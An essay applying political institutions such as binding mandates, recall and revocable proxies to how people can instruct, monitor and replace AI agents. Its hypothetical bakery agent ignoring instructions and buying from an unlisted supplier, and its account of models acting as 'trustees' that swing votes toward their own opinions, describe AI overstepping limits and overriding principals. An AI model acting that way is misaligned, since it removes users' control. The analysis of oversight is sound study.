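# Recall, Binding Mandates and Revocable Proxies as Models for Replacing AI Agents

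## Taking back authority: three institutions, and what replacing an AI agent involves

People who give someone else authority usually want to be able to take it back, and three institutions are built around that power. An imperative mandate requires a representative to follow instructions or face removal. Recall allows voters to remove an official before the term ends. A revocable proxy is a vote or power that one person lends to another and can reclaim at any time. Political thinkers and lawyers developed all three for human representatives, but the same problem arises with AI agents, software that carries out tasks for people with little supervision. Someone who lets an agent book flights or answer mail may later want to replace it or stop using one.

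Suppose the residents of an apartment building need a new roof and send a neighbour, Marta, to deal with the contractors. The residents are the principal, the person or group who authorises someone to act on their behalf. Marta is the agent, who acts with that authority; an agent can be a person or an AI system. If the residents tell her to take the lowest bid from a licensed firm and sign nothing above $60,000, she is a delegate, a representative who should do what the principal has said. If they ask her to get the building a good roof and let her work out what that means, she is a trustee, a representative who should use her own judgement about the principal's good, though most real agents are partly delegates and partly trustees.

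### The three institutions

Vandamme (2024), in *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate*, defines an imperative mandate as delegation under clear instructions, where a delegate who departs from them can lose the mandate. If Marta breaks her instructions by signing at $70,000, the residents can take the job away from her. In the crudest version, a delegate loses her place for any departure, whatever her excuse, though Vandamme suspects that this version exists mostly in the minds of its opponents. In practice, delegates can usually go back to the assembly that sent them, explain a problem such as every bid coming in high, and ask for new instructions. Under the opposite arrangement, the free mandate, instructions have no legal force and the representative normally serves a fixed term. Rousseau and Marx praised the imperative mandate, but the French, German and Italian constitutions forbid it for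 members of parliament.

Recall needs no instructions. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, defines it in its *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019) as a popular vote to remove an elected official. The commission uses "revocation" when a town council dismisses a mayor it chose, as can happen in Estonia, and "destitution" when a court or another body removes an official for breaking the law. Unlike an imperative mandate, whose instructions bind a delegate every day, recall has no force until enough voters trigger it. In Croatia 20% of local voters can propose the recall of a mayor; in South Korea the figure is generally 15%. Some countries also require a reason. British voters can petition to recall a member of parliament only after a custodial sentence, a suspension from the House of a certain length, or a conviction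 for false expense claims. The Venice Commission would rather not list grounds for recalling mayors, because the vote expresses a loss of confidence, and would use demanding procedures to keep such votes rare.

A revocable proxy answers to one person rather than to an electorate. A resident who cannot attend the meeting about the roof lends Marta her vote and can take it back whenever she likes. Liquid democracy extends this arrangement to a whole voting system, in which each person votes directly or lends the vote to a proxy, who may pass it on. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes the loan as a conditional instruction. The proxy votes only on issues where the lender does not, so she can make one decision herself without ending the arrangement. She can also move her vote to someone else at any time, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes of online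 organisations whose token holders vote on their affairs.

| | Who may withdraw authority | On what grounds | How fast | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative mandate | The assembly or voters who gave the instructions | Departure from the instructions, usually after the delegate has explained herself | As fast as they can meet | A new delegate |
| Recall | The electorate, by popular vote | Any, or only those that the law lists | Often months | A successor, usually by election |
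| Revocable proxy | The individual lender | None needed | At once, until the proxy has voted | The lender herself, or another proxy |

Withdrawal gets slower as more people have to agree to it. In Buenos Aires, a recall petition needs signatures from 20% of registered voters, and nobody can file one in the first year of a term or the last six months. The authorities then have ninety days to call the vote. A voter who has lent her vote to a proxy can take it back immediately, but the proxy continues to represent everyone else. A person with a private AI assistant is in much the same position as that voter. Tenants whose city uses one AI system to sort housing applications would need something closer to recall.

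### What "replacing" an AI agent can mean

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe AI agents as software that perceives the world, reasons, and acts autonomously on a user's instructions. In one example, a user asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora with beach time and some "cool experiences", and the software books and pays for it within an hour. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives a more open-ended example, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. Whether or not the user means to, this instruction gives the agent a trustee's discretion, because it sets the goal and leaves almost everything else open, including which platforms to use and whether the agent may pass work to other agents.

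Suppose the Bora Bora traveller is unhappy with her agent. Several different changes could count as replacing it. She can cancel its permissions by withdrawing her card and email login, so that it can still suggest hotels but not book them. She can change its instructions, for instance by requiring her approval before each payment. Someone can switch the underlying model, which is the trained system that selects each step, and the assistant may still keep its name, its notes on her tastes and its access to her accounts. Or she can end the delegation and book the trip herself.

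She controls only some of this. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and the law of agency, describes the layers of control. A trainer builds the model, a host configures its standing instructions, an application developer adds prompts and tools, and the user types a request. One company may fill several of these roles, so it is simpler to think of three parties: the user, the company that deploys the agent, and the model developer.

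The user can cancel the permissions she granted and rewrite her own requests. The deploying company connects the tools and writes the standing instructions, so it can change both for all its customers at once, and it usually picks the model too. The model's developer can retrain or retire the model, which changes agents whose users it has never met. The user may be able to end the arrangement by leaving, the company by closing the service, and, if the company has no substitute, the developer by withdrawing the model.

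These parties do not have equal authority. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that developers' prompts override users' prompts for reasons of safety and security, so a user's new instruction may have no effect where the two conflict. The user may also get a new agent without asking for one when the company changes the model behind a familiar name. If she switches to a competing assistant, she may still have the same agent, since both assistants can run on the same model.

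Sometimes the user is not the principal. The paper describes a hypothetical traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The agent follows her request, but she is at best a third party dealing with the airline's representative. She can use another airline, but the decision to replace the agent belongs to Alaska Airlines.

### The right to delegate, and the platform's veto

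A further party appears when the agent works inside an account on someone else's website. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorise an automated proxy to use privileges that she already has. The right has four defining features:

- It is revocable: she can withdraw the authorisation and cut off the agent's access.
- It is identity-preserving: the account remains hers, and the agent acts as her representative.
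- It is scope-limited: the agent may do only what her account already permits and she has authorised.
- It is mode-specific: it governs whether she uses the account by hand or through software, and opens no new door into the platform.

Zhang and Xu argue that without revocability, delegation starts to look like giving the account away. They want revocation to invalidate live credentials, stop pending actions and, where applicable, trigger data deletion, without closing the user's account.

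Zhang and Xu worry mainly, though, that the platform can also end the delegation, by blocking automated access. In their economic model, the user and the agent's provider spend money on making the agent work on a particular platform, which can then threaten to shut the agent out and demand a share of the gains. Because the user and provider expect this, they invest too little. An unconditional right for users to delegate would reduce that problem, but some of the harm from careless automation would fall on other people, such as the friends whose messages an agent reads. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification, under which a platform could not refuse an agent that met set standards merely because it was a machine.

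In a simulation loosely modelled on online shopping, the provider's investment was 47% of the efficient level under the platform's veto and 94% under certification. The parameters were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so the percentages are no guide to any actual company. The finding that a provider invests less under a platform veto than under user control is more robust, because it held in all 14 variants of the model tested. A user may be free to dismiss an agent at any moment, but she can still lose a good one if the platform locks it out.

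### What agency law adds

The common law has long allowed a principal to dismiss a human agent in nearly all cases. The UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016) shows how far this power extends. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, sold wine in Britain through an agent, D&D Wines, which collected the price from retailers and deducted its commission. D&D went into administration in April 2012, when two retailers still owed about A$875,000. Two days later Angove's gave notice that D&D could no longer collect the money. D&D's liquidators replied that D&D needed the authority to recover its commission.

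The court sided with Angove's and held that the notice took effect immediately. A principal can generally revoke an agent's authority even if their contract calls it irrevocable. The agent may have a claim for damages, but it cannot keep acting for the principal. Lord Sumption explained that agency is a relationship of loyalty, which courts do not compel people to continue. The main exception applies when the authority is meant to secure an interest of the agent's own, such as a debt the principal owes it, and the parties have agreed that the authority is irrevocable. An agent's wish to keep earning commission does not count as such an interest.

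American law has the same general rule. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of that law, adds two points about timing. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Even then, the agent may keep "apparent authority", which lets it bind the principal in dealings with outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that it still acts for her. The D.C. Code similarly protects people who deal with the holder of a power of attorney without actual knowledge that the power has ended. An AI agent can likewise remain able to act after its authority is revoked. A hotel's booking system, for example, will keep accepting the agent's credentials until someone cancels them, which is why Zhang and Xu put live credentials and pending actions on their list.

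An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the law's sense, and Desai and Riedl advise against applying agency law to it directly. They use that law instead to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. Used this way, the rule on revocation requires very little of principals. A principal can dismiss an agent without a good reason, but she must have legal capacity. If she loses it, the agent's authority normally lapses unless she has signed a durable power of attorney. The rule does not require her to be able to judge the agent's work, and many people with full legal capacity have no idea whether their lawyer is any good.

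### Four things a principal needs

Replacing an agent benefits a principal only if she has the legal right to remove it, the practical means to do so, the ability to judge when she should, and a better alternative. She may have some of these without the others.

The right of removal is the formal power to end an agent's authority, whether or not the principal can use it well. Angove's had this right, but the passenger talking to the airline's AI system does not, even if she can clearly see that the system is useless.

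The practical means of taking back authority are whatever a decision needs to take effect, such as a notice, a cancelled credential or enough votes. In 2013 opponents of Warsaw's mayor secured a recall vote. Nobody disputed that the people of Warsaw had the right to remove her, but her party called for a boycott. She stayed in office because about 25% of registered voters took part and the law required 29%.

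A principal has some ability to judge an agent if she can tell, better than chance, whether it should be replaced. Let *h* be the probability that she wants the agent out when it should go, and *f* the probability that she wants it out when it should stay. She does better than chance if *h* is greater than *f*. A resident who demands Marta's removal at every meeting is right whenever Marta should go, but the resident shows no judgement, because she demands it just as often when Marta is doing well, so her *h* and *f* are both 1.

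A better alternative is someone or something that would do the job better than the present agent. In small Spanish villages that govern themselves by open meeting, residents must elect a new mayor in the same motion that removes the old one. Someone who lends a proxy can always act for herself instead, but the user of an AI agent may have taken it on for a task that she cannot do. This requirement also overlaps with the ability to judge, because whether to replace an agent depends partly on what would replace it.

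With AI agents, some of the four can easily be present without the others. A user may be able to cancel an agent in seconds but unable to tell whether it has prepared her tax return properly. She might rely on a monitor, a third party (human or AI) that assesses the agent for her. The question is whether a right to replace AI agents is any use to principals who hold it and can exercise it but cannot judge when they should, and whether a monitor could supply that judgement.

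## The case for binding instructions and recall at will

Much of the appeal of the imperative mandate is that a principal who has written down what she wants can check her agent's work against it, even if she knows little about the work. If the residents who sent Marta to find a roofer never decided what they wanted, she decides what counts as a good roof, and nobody can show that she got it wrong. If they did decide but cannot remove her, she can ignore their decision. Defenders of binding instructions think that in both cases the power the residents lent Marta has become her own.

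### How lent power becomes the agent's own

Rousseau, the best-known source of this argument, at first rejected representatives altogether. In *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he held that a people cannot hand its will to someone else. A deputy's will is either the same as the people's or different. He concluded that deputies are only "stewards" who can settle nothing for good, and that a law the people have not ratified in person is not a law. He thought the English were free only while they were electing a parliament, though they believed they were free all the time.

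As stated, this argument overlooks that a deputy might agree with his voters on nine questions out of ten. But it doesn't depend on constant disagreement. If the voters have given no instructions and cannot remove him, he decides the tenth question as he likes, and they were relying on luck for the other nine as well. Republican political theory starts from a similar idea, that a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if he uses it kindly. In *Citizen Marx*, Leipold (2024) argues that republicanism deeply informed the thinking of Karl Marx, who became the most famous advocate of revocable delegates.

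In *Considerations on the Government of Poland* (1772), Rousseau accepted that Poland needed deputies because it was too large for its citizens to meet in one place. His main fear was bribery, because he thought representatives were easy to corrupt, though hard to deceive. He thought a whole citizen body was easy to deceive but impossible to corrupt, and he preferred that risk because one can explain things to people who are mistaken, while little will restrain someone who takes bribes. He wrote that the English court would go bankrupt if it had to buy parliament every year, but that buying one that sat for seven years was well worth the money. He recommended frequent elections, which make bribery more expensive, and strict instructions, which leave a deputy less discretion to sell.

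This preference matters for principals who cannot judge their agents. Rousseau conceded that citizens are easily fooled but still gave them the last word, assuming that someone could correct them. That assumption is weakest when the deputy is the person best placed to explain matters.

Twenty years later Jean-François Varlet, a radical in the French Revolution, wrote a proposal for a "special and imperative mandate" for deputies to the National Convention. *The electoral strategy of libertarian municipalism* (Van Outryve, 2025) quotes its central claim that electing people is only the first act of sovereignty and drafting their mandates is the second. Varlet expected deputies without mandates to substitute their own will for the people's. He regarded deputies as "mandataries" rather than representatives, and wanted the law to hold them to their instructions while organised citizens kept watch.

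According to the anarchist essay *Going Beyond Picking Rulers* (Anarcho, 2011), the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon demanded both the imperative mandate and "permanent revocability" in March 1848. His collaborator Charles-François Chevé thought that without these powers the master ends up obeying his employees. Proudhon then sat in the National Assembly, where he quickly lost touch with the people outside it. He was so absorbed in legislative work that he no longer knew what was happening in the national workshops, the government's job scheme for the unemployed. His experience is a better argument for making delegates report back than stories about corruption, because it shows that a well-meaning agent can drift away from his principals just by being busy.

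Marx found the arrangement he wanted in the Paris Commune, the radical government that ran the city for 72 days in the spring of 1871. In *The Civil War in France*, his pamphlet of that year, he described a plan for the whole country in which villages would send delegates to a district assembly and the districts would send deputies to Paris. Buick's *Democracy and Delegates* quotes his condition that each delegate be "at any time revocable" and bound by formal instructions. According to Leipold's *Social Republic*, Marx had come to believe that workers could not simply take over the existing state and use it for their own ends, so representative government had to be replaced by delegates subject to mandates, recall and frequent elections. Popp-Madsen and Kets (2021), in *Workers’ Councils and Radical Democracy*, note that the delegates would earn only a worker's wage.

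Leipold sees imperative mandates as a promising way to stop elites from capturing democratic governments, but his own proposal is more modest than Marx's. *Imperative Mandates* separates limited mandates, which let constituents bind their representatives on certain issues, from comprehensive ones, which cover everything. Leipold argues that existing democracies could largely accommodate limited mandates, though a right to recall representatives immediately might give voters a similar amount of accountability. Comprehensive mandates would require a different kind of democracy, built on federated assemblies. If he is right about immediate recall, voters don't always need to write everything down, because they can remove a representative for ignoring wishes they never put in a mandate, provided they notice.

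### Instruct, report, renegotiate, remove

In Poland, local assemblies of nobles called dietines sent deputies to the national diet. In *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, Rousseau proposed that a committee chosen by the nobles draft the deputies' instructions, which the full assembly would have to read, debate and approve before anyone went home. The deputies would take the original with them and leave a signed copy in the archive. When they returned, the dietine would meet specially to hear their report. A deputy could stand again if he had followed his instructions, but would be barred for life if he had not.

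Rousseau expected these instructions to cover nearly everything, because the diet was supposed to stay out of the details of administration. If something unforeseen came up, a deputy could speak his own mind as long as he did nothing contrary to what his constituents had expressly said. If he breached his instructions, the diet's decision would still stand. Rousseau would let the dietines punish the deputy, even by beheading him, but they still had to obey the law.

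A newer version lets the assembly step in before anything becomes final. Van Outryve (2025), in *Rethinking representation as delegation in the framework of communalist direct democracy*, describes towns that govern themselves through open assemblies, each with at most 1,000 to 1,500 people, and send delegates to a regional council. It works as follows:

1. The assembly debates an issue on the council's agenda and gives its delegate written instructions.
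2. At the council, the delegate states her assembly's position, explains the reasons for it and questions the other delegates. She may argue, but she may not decide.
3. If one decision fits within everybody's instructions, the delegates coordinate it. If none does, they decide nothing and go home.
4. Each delegate reports what she heard and answers for what she did. Her assembly can revise the instructions in light of the new information, and it can send her back or recall her and send someone else.
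5. Once a proposal satisfies all the assemblies, they ratify it themselves.

Friedrich Engels objected that if every delegate arrives with binding instructions on every point, there is no reason to hold the meeting. Anarcho quotes this objection with some irritation. Van Outryve takes up much the same problem when she asks why technology could not simply coordinate the written mandates. She answers that it could not do so when the mandates conflict. She therefore treats a mandate as a set of limits on the decision, and the delegates look for a proposal that falls within everyone's limits.

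But at the council, the delegate has to interpret the limits. Van Outryve relies on recall to deter delegates from stretching their mandates, and she expects assemblies to argue over whether a delegate has done so. Removing a delegate for breach therefore takes judgment, because the assembly has to decide what its mandate meant, often after the delegate has argued for a different interpretation.

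The procedure is also slow, and assemblies that keep disagreeing will reach no decision, which is one reason Edmund Burke's followers prefer representatives who use their own judgement. In *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate*, Vandamme calls a mandate that delegates can renegotiate "the perfect form of accountability", but he finds it far too cumbersome for mass democracy and would let voters recall only representatives who break key promises without a convincing excuse. He thinks the full procedure can work if the chain of delegation is short, decisions are few, and the people who gave the mandate are easy to bring together.

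### From medieval towns to the soviets

The imperative mandate is much older than its radical defenders. Tomba (2018), in *Who's Afraid of the Imperative Mandate?*, traces it to the Middle Ages, when many towns and assemblies had political authority of their own and no state monopolised power. The Dutch Republic still used it in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Members of its States General had to go back to their constituents when an important question arose that their instructions did not cover, much as an ambassador consults his government. (The comparison is John Stuart Mill's, and Buick quotes it, although Mill was describing a practice that he opposed.)

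Tomba considers the system incompatible with the modern state, and the history of revolutionary France supports that view. French constitutions have prohibited the imperative mandate since 1791. Even the constitution of June 1793, written less than a year after Varlet's project, declared that each deputy belonged to the whole nation. Varlet's faction, the Enragés, soon lost out to Robespierre and his allies, although Robespierre had been the first to call deputies the people's "clerks".

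The Paris Commune revived the idea of representatives as clerks. Its Declaration to the French People claimed a permanent right to control and revoke officials, and on 19 May 1871, nine days before the Commune fell, the newspaper of a Paris political club called the elected members the people's "mere clerks". Parisians clearly wanted a right of recall, but there is no firm evidence that they used it. Buick quotes Marx's statement that the councillors were "responsible and revocable at short terms", but names nobody who lost a seat this way. The national system of bound delegates was still only a plan when the French government crushed the Commune, and 72 days of civil war would have been a poor test of recall.

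Workers' councils took up the model after the First World War. In November 1918 they held the highest authority in many German cities, and communists in Hungary set up a council republic that lasted only a few months. Russia has a much longer record, because the right to recall deputies stayed in Soviet law for decades. In 1917 Lenin endorsed Marx's account of the Commune and applied it to the soviets, the Russian workers' councils. After taking power he treated them as temporary instruments of the Bolshevik party. Popp-Madsen and Kets find that the party's interference had corrupted the soviets by 1918. Anarcho lists some of the party's methods, including packing and gerrymandering soviets and disbanding those with non-Bolshevik majorities.

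Buick sees a warning in Lenin's description of public servants as "simply carrying out our instructions". "Our" meant the working class, but in practice a party that had appointed itself to speak for that class would decide what the instructions were, and anyone who displeased its leaders could lose their post at once. Buick and Anarcho are socialists who loathe the Bolsheviks, so they are not impartial, but academic historians agree with them that the party dominated the soviets.

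It is unclear how many deputies Soviet voters removed on their own initiative. Even if voters removed a bad deputy, they would have had to accept another approved by the party, so recall could replace the deputy but change little else. A deputy without job security also tends to obey whoever can dismiss her, which in the Soviet Union was the party, even though the law gave voters that power. Recall at will therefore made deputies easier to control without making them more accountable to the public.

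### Commercy's charter

A more recent attempt took place in Commercy, a town of about 5,400 people in north-east France. In November 2018 the local Yellow Vests, part of a national protest movement that began over fuel taxes, built a shack on the main square and held daily assemblies there. They called on other groups to choose delegates only with "imperative, recallable and rotating mandates". After the movement faded, some members decided to put the town council under the control of a citizens' assembly. Their 31 candidates in the March 2020 municipal election made only one commitment, to vote as the assembly told them. Van Outryve spent 36 days in the town over almost two years, attending assemblies and interviewing candidates before and after the vote.

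The group had no legal backing. France's constitution bans imperative mandates, and voters have no way to remove a councillor before the term ends. A seat also belongs to the individual who wins it, so the assembly could not take it back. Instead, the candidates publicly signed a charter promising to submit to the assembly's decisions, and they mentioned it in the official programme sent to every voter.

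The charter contained no penalties. When Van Outryve asked what would happen to a councillor who broke it, one candidate said the councillor should be expelled but didn't know how. Another imagined a people's court like those in Rojava, a region of Syria that has experimented with assemblies of this kind. Several relied on social pressure, because in a town this size a councillor who betrayed the assembly would keep running into the people she had betrayed. One activist predicted that a disloyal mayor "won't dare look us in the face". The group also put more effort into choosing candidates it trusted, because it would have no way to remove them afterwards.

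Nobody found out whether this would have worked, because the list won 9.77% of the vote and missed the second round by four votes. The Yellow Vests' earlier experience with rotation was discouraging, though. At first they managed to rotate the jobs of chairing meetings and taking minutes, but over time the jobs went mostly to men who had done similar work before, and the others were content to let them. Nobody suggested rotating the councillors, and Van Outryve suspects this was because a group of political beginners did not want to lose what a councillor would have learned about running a town. The group had organised to keep power away from leaders and still let some of it go to whoever was good at the job. A busy person has far less reason to resist leaving power with a competent AI agent.

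### A mandate for an AI agent

An AI agent that buys, books or files things is closer to an official than to a lawmaker, and even Rousseau accepted that officials could act on the people's behalf. In a passage reprinted in *Delegating Legislative Power*, he described government as a commission whose power the people can "limit, modify or recover" whenever they please. The Venice Commission similarly says that the classic prohibition on imperative mandates applies to members of deliberative bodies, not to holders of executive office. The traditional constitutional objection to binding instructions is therefore no reason to leave a purchasing agent without them.

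Suppose Ines, who owns a bakery, uses an AI agent to order supplies. Her instructions fit on half a page. The agent may buy bread flour, butter and packaging from three named suppliers. It may spend up to $1,200 per order and $4,000 per month. It must log each order along with the instruction that permits it, send her a summary every Friday, and ask her about anything the instructions don't settle. If she doesn't answer in time, it should buy the smallest amount that will keep the bakery open.

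One Thursday afternoon the usual flour is out of stock, and the supplier offers one with less protein at the same price. Orders close at six, and Ines will run out on Saturday. In her instructions, Ines wrote "bread flour" and nothing about protein. Rousseau's rule for unforeseen matters would let the agent buy the substitute, since she has not forbidden it, but she chose the Dutch rule, which requires the agent to consult her. The agent messages her with the problem, the deadline and what it will order if she doesn't reply. Ines spends about three minutes replying that the new flour will do for rolls but not for sourdough, telling the agent to buy 50 kilograms, and adding a line about protein to the instructions.

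Suppose instead that the agent ignores her instructions and orders half a tonne of flour from a wholesaler that is not on her list. This is a clear breach, and she can see it in the log. She cancels the agent's access to her payment card and supplier accounts, so it can buy nothing more for her. She may still have to pay for the flour if the agent had apparent authority. The Polish nobles were in a similar position, since they could punish their deputy but were still bound by what he had done.

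Some of this is easier with software than with people. A dietine relied largely on the deputy's own account of his conduct, whereas Ines can check the agent's summary against invoices and bank records that the agent did not write and cannot alter. She can also cut the agent off without waiting for a meeting. An assembly cannot prevent a delegate from voting against his instructions, but Ines can make some breaches impossible in advance, for example by giving the agent a payment card that declines anything over $1,200.

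Ines meets the two of Vandamme's conditions for a workable mandate that give mass democracies the most trouble. Her chain of delegation has one link, at least until the agent starts handing work to other agents, and the person who gave the mandate is easy to find. The number of decisions is harder to manage. If the agent asks about every gap in its instructions, she may get forty questions a day, and if she approves them all without reading them, she has in effect given it a free mandate. If she tells it to ask less often, it will have to use more judgement, and the instructions will bind it less.

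She also can't rely, as the candidates in Commercy did, on her agent having to face its neighbours. The nearest substitute is the reputation of the company that supplies it. That company's standing instructions can override hers, so being able to cancel the agent does not give her the final say over how it behaves while she is using it, just as the right of recall did not give Soviet voters control over their deputies.

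The biggest difficulty is that instructions don't cover every case, and logs and cancel buttons don't fix that. The log can show that the agent bought a low-protein flour, but not whether "bread flour" was supposed to include it. Ines can settle that because she is a baker. She needs no expertise to check a rule like the spending limit, since anybody can see that $1,300 is more than $1,200. Such checks are the best thing binding instructions offer a principal who cannot judge her agent's work, because they replace part of the question of whether it is doing well with the much easier question of whether it did what she said.

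They do this only for the things she knew to write down. If Ines asks the same agent to choose her business insurance, she can cap the premium and insist on a licensed insurer, but she may not know which exclusions to rule out. The agent could buy her a nearly worthless policy without breaking any instruction. Even if it stopped to ask, as a good delegate should, whether she accepts an exclusion for gradual water damage, she would have to guess.

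## The case for discretion, with removal at set times or for stated reasons

The agent asked Ines about water damage because her instructions didn't settle the question, but it was better able to answer than she was. She might do better to let it choose the policy and judge it later, either on a set date or when it commits one of a few listed faults. Most democracies treat their legislators roughly this way. The best-known arguments for doing so are about 250 years old, and not all of them work for software.

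### Burke, Sieyès and the ban on instructions

In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), Burke, newly elected to parliament, told his voters that he would not take orders from them. The other winning candidate had just spoken in favour of binding instructions. Burke agreed that his voters' wishes should carry great weight and that he should always put their interests above his own. But he thought that he owed them his judgement as well as his work, and that he would betray them if he gave up that judgement to please them.

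Edmund Burke conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he thought government was a matter of reasoning, and he saw no sense in voters deciding before the discussion, perhaps three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He saw parliament as the assembly of one nation, not a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests, so he thought a member should oppose his own town if it wanted something clearly bad for everyone else.

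Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a leading figure of the early French Revolution, took the same position in 1789, when many deputies had arrived with written instructions from home. He argued that each deputy represented the whole nation. The Venice Commission credits both men with the classic theory of the free mandate, which the constitutions of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Moldova now protect. The rules for members of the European Parliament go further and void any agreement about how a member will use the mandate. Although Germany's constitution protects the free mandate, the commission finds that the older tradition of delegates sent by sovereign states survives in the country's upper house, the Bundesrat.

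Burke's point about judgement applies to Ines's agent, since an agent that follows a mistaken instruction may serve her worse than one that doesn't. But the agent has no country to serve ahead of her, so his point about the nation doesn't apply. If it paid too much for flour to help the milling industry, she would be right to get rid of it.

### Four reasons for independence, and an agent that can ask

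In *Rethinking the Imperative Mandate*, Vandamme collects four arguments for giving representatives some independence. All four depend at least partly on the assumption that consulting the principal is slow or difficult, but an AI agent can often consult its principal in seconds.

The first is that nobody can foresee everything. A government elected on a promise to cut spending may face a pandemic, when people who can't work need income support, and its own voters may no longer want the cuts. Asking millions of voters again would take months, but Ines's agent can ask her, as it did about the flour. It still needs discretion when she is asleep, when an offer lasts ninety seconds, or when it has so many questions that she stops reading them. These are good reasons to let it act first and report afterwards, but only on matters that can't wait.

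Representatives may also know more than their voters, sometimes because of what they learn after the election. Vandamme imagines a party that promises a new stadium, commissions a feasibility study once in power, and finds strong reasons to drop the plan. He assumes only that politicians work on such questions full time and have staff to help them, not that they are wiser than anyone else. Fast messages don't weaken this argument, because Ines would receive the question without the knowledge she needs to answer it. The agent can explain gradual water damage to her, and it often should. But she would then be relying on its explanation instead of its choice, which helps only if she understands enough to notice a bad explanation.

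The third argument is about fairness to minorities. Suppose a majority supports a reform of unemployment benefits, and a group representing the unemployed then shows that the reform would have an unfair effect nobody expected. Representatives with a free mandate can abandon it. Ines is her agent's only principal, so the agent has no outvoted minority to protect, although it shouldn't cheat her suppliers. But a city's AI system for sorting housing applications could poll every tenant within an hour, and that wouldn't help newcomers if the majority told it to put them at the bottom of the list.

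Finally, representatives need room to compromise. Delegates with strict orders can't trade one demand for another, and Vandamme considers such orders unworkable wherever parties have to form coalitions. Referring every compromise back to the voters would be far too slow for a country, but an agent buying butter can easily show Ines the supplier's offer before accepting it. If the supplier also uses an agent and the two exchange fifty offers a minute, Ines can give her agent a maximum price and let it bargain below that.

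If an agent has one principal and she answers her messages, the case for discretion rests mostly on the second argument, that the agent should decide when it knows more than she does. In those cases she will also find it hardest to tell whether it decided well.

### What happens when a model votes as a trustee

AI researchers have reached a similar argument by studying sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree too readily with their users. Sycophancy can please a user now and leave her worse off later. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model votes for what it judges to be good for a person instead of what she would choose.

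The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models, all now old, then voted on policy proposals on behalf of each person. Experts largely agree about five of the topics: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination. They don't agree about the rest, which included immigration and the minimum wage. The researchers also wrote a reversed version of each proposal to check whether the wording affected the votes.

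In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well off she would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. A formula then added up the scores for each option:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, and α, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how much the later years count. The vote went to the option with the higher total. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first five years and 70 in each of the five later periods, while "no" scores 60 throughout. If α is 0, only the first five years count and "no" wins by 60 to 40. If α is 1, all thirty years count equally and "yes" wins by 390 to 360. The researchers also tried a simpler method with one short-term and one long-term score.

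The researchers had separately asked each model which side it favoured, without reference to any voter. On the contested topics, trustee votes that gave heavy weight to the long term moved towards the model's own opinion. Agreement with that opinion rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. Average support for more immigration across the models rose from 59% to 92%.

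A model acting as trustee overrode some people much more than others. On contested topics, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the model's opinion 19% of the time in the delegate condition and almost 62% in the trustee condition. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

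On the topics where experts agree, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts. For instance, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues think this benefit might justify the bias elsewhere. But every model already agreed with the experts on all five topics, so the result doesn't show whether the models were deferring to expertise or voting their own opinions. GPT-4o mini was also inconsistent. On tariffs, its agreement with its own opinion fell from 64% to 3% when it acted as a trustee, and its answers depended on how the question was worded.

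The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or the trustee had served them well. The study does show that "do what's best for me" can produce very different decisions from "do what I'd do", and that the difference tends to follow the model's opinions. A person who knows which questions experts have settled could ask for a trustee on those and a delegate on the rest, but Ines doesn't know whether insurance experts agree about water damage.

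### How much an agent has to get right

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when a principal should delegate a decision. Their answer depends on the agent's alignment (how closely its goals match the principal's), its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (the range of actions and problems open to it). The principal is usually unsure about all three.

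They first consider a principal who would give the agent any decision whatsoever. If the two share the same goals, this makes sense only if she has "total trust" in its beliefs. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must come to expect the same:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

E_π stands for her expectation and E for the agent's. If X is next year's profit and she hears that the agent expects at least $50,000, she must expect at least $50,000 too. The condition is stricter when their goals can differ. Once she has learned everything the agent believes and wants, it must prefer one action to another whenever she does. Hardly anyone could meet this condition with an accountant, let alone with software.

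Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she opens it, she makes $2 on average. Bob can rule out one amount that isn't in the box before he decides. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would make her about $2.33 on average. But half the time he values opening the box at $4 more than she does, and half the time at $3 less. This lowers her average to about $1.92 if he decides, so she should decide for herself even though he is better informed.

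Reach can outweigh that kind of misalignment. In another example, Bob has the same goals and information as Alice, but he can open two good boxes that she can't. If each box is equally likely to come up, her average payoff rises from about $0.67 to $1.90, so she would gain even if Bob charged her a dollar. Reach can also hurt her, because an agent with more options also has worse ones available.

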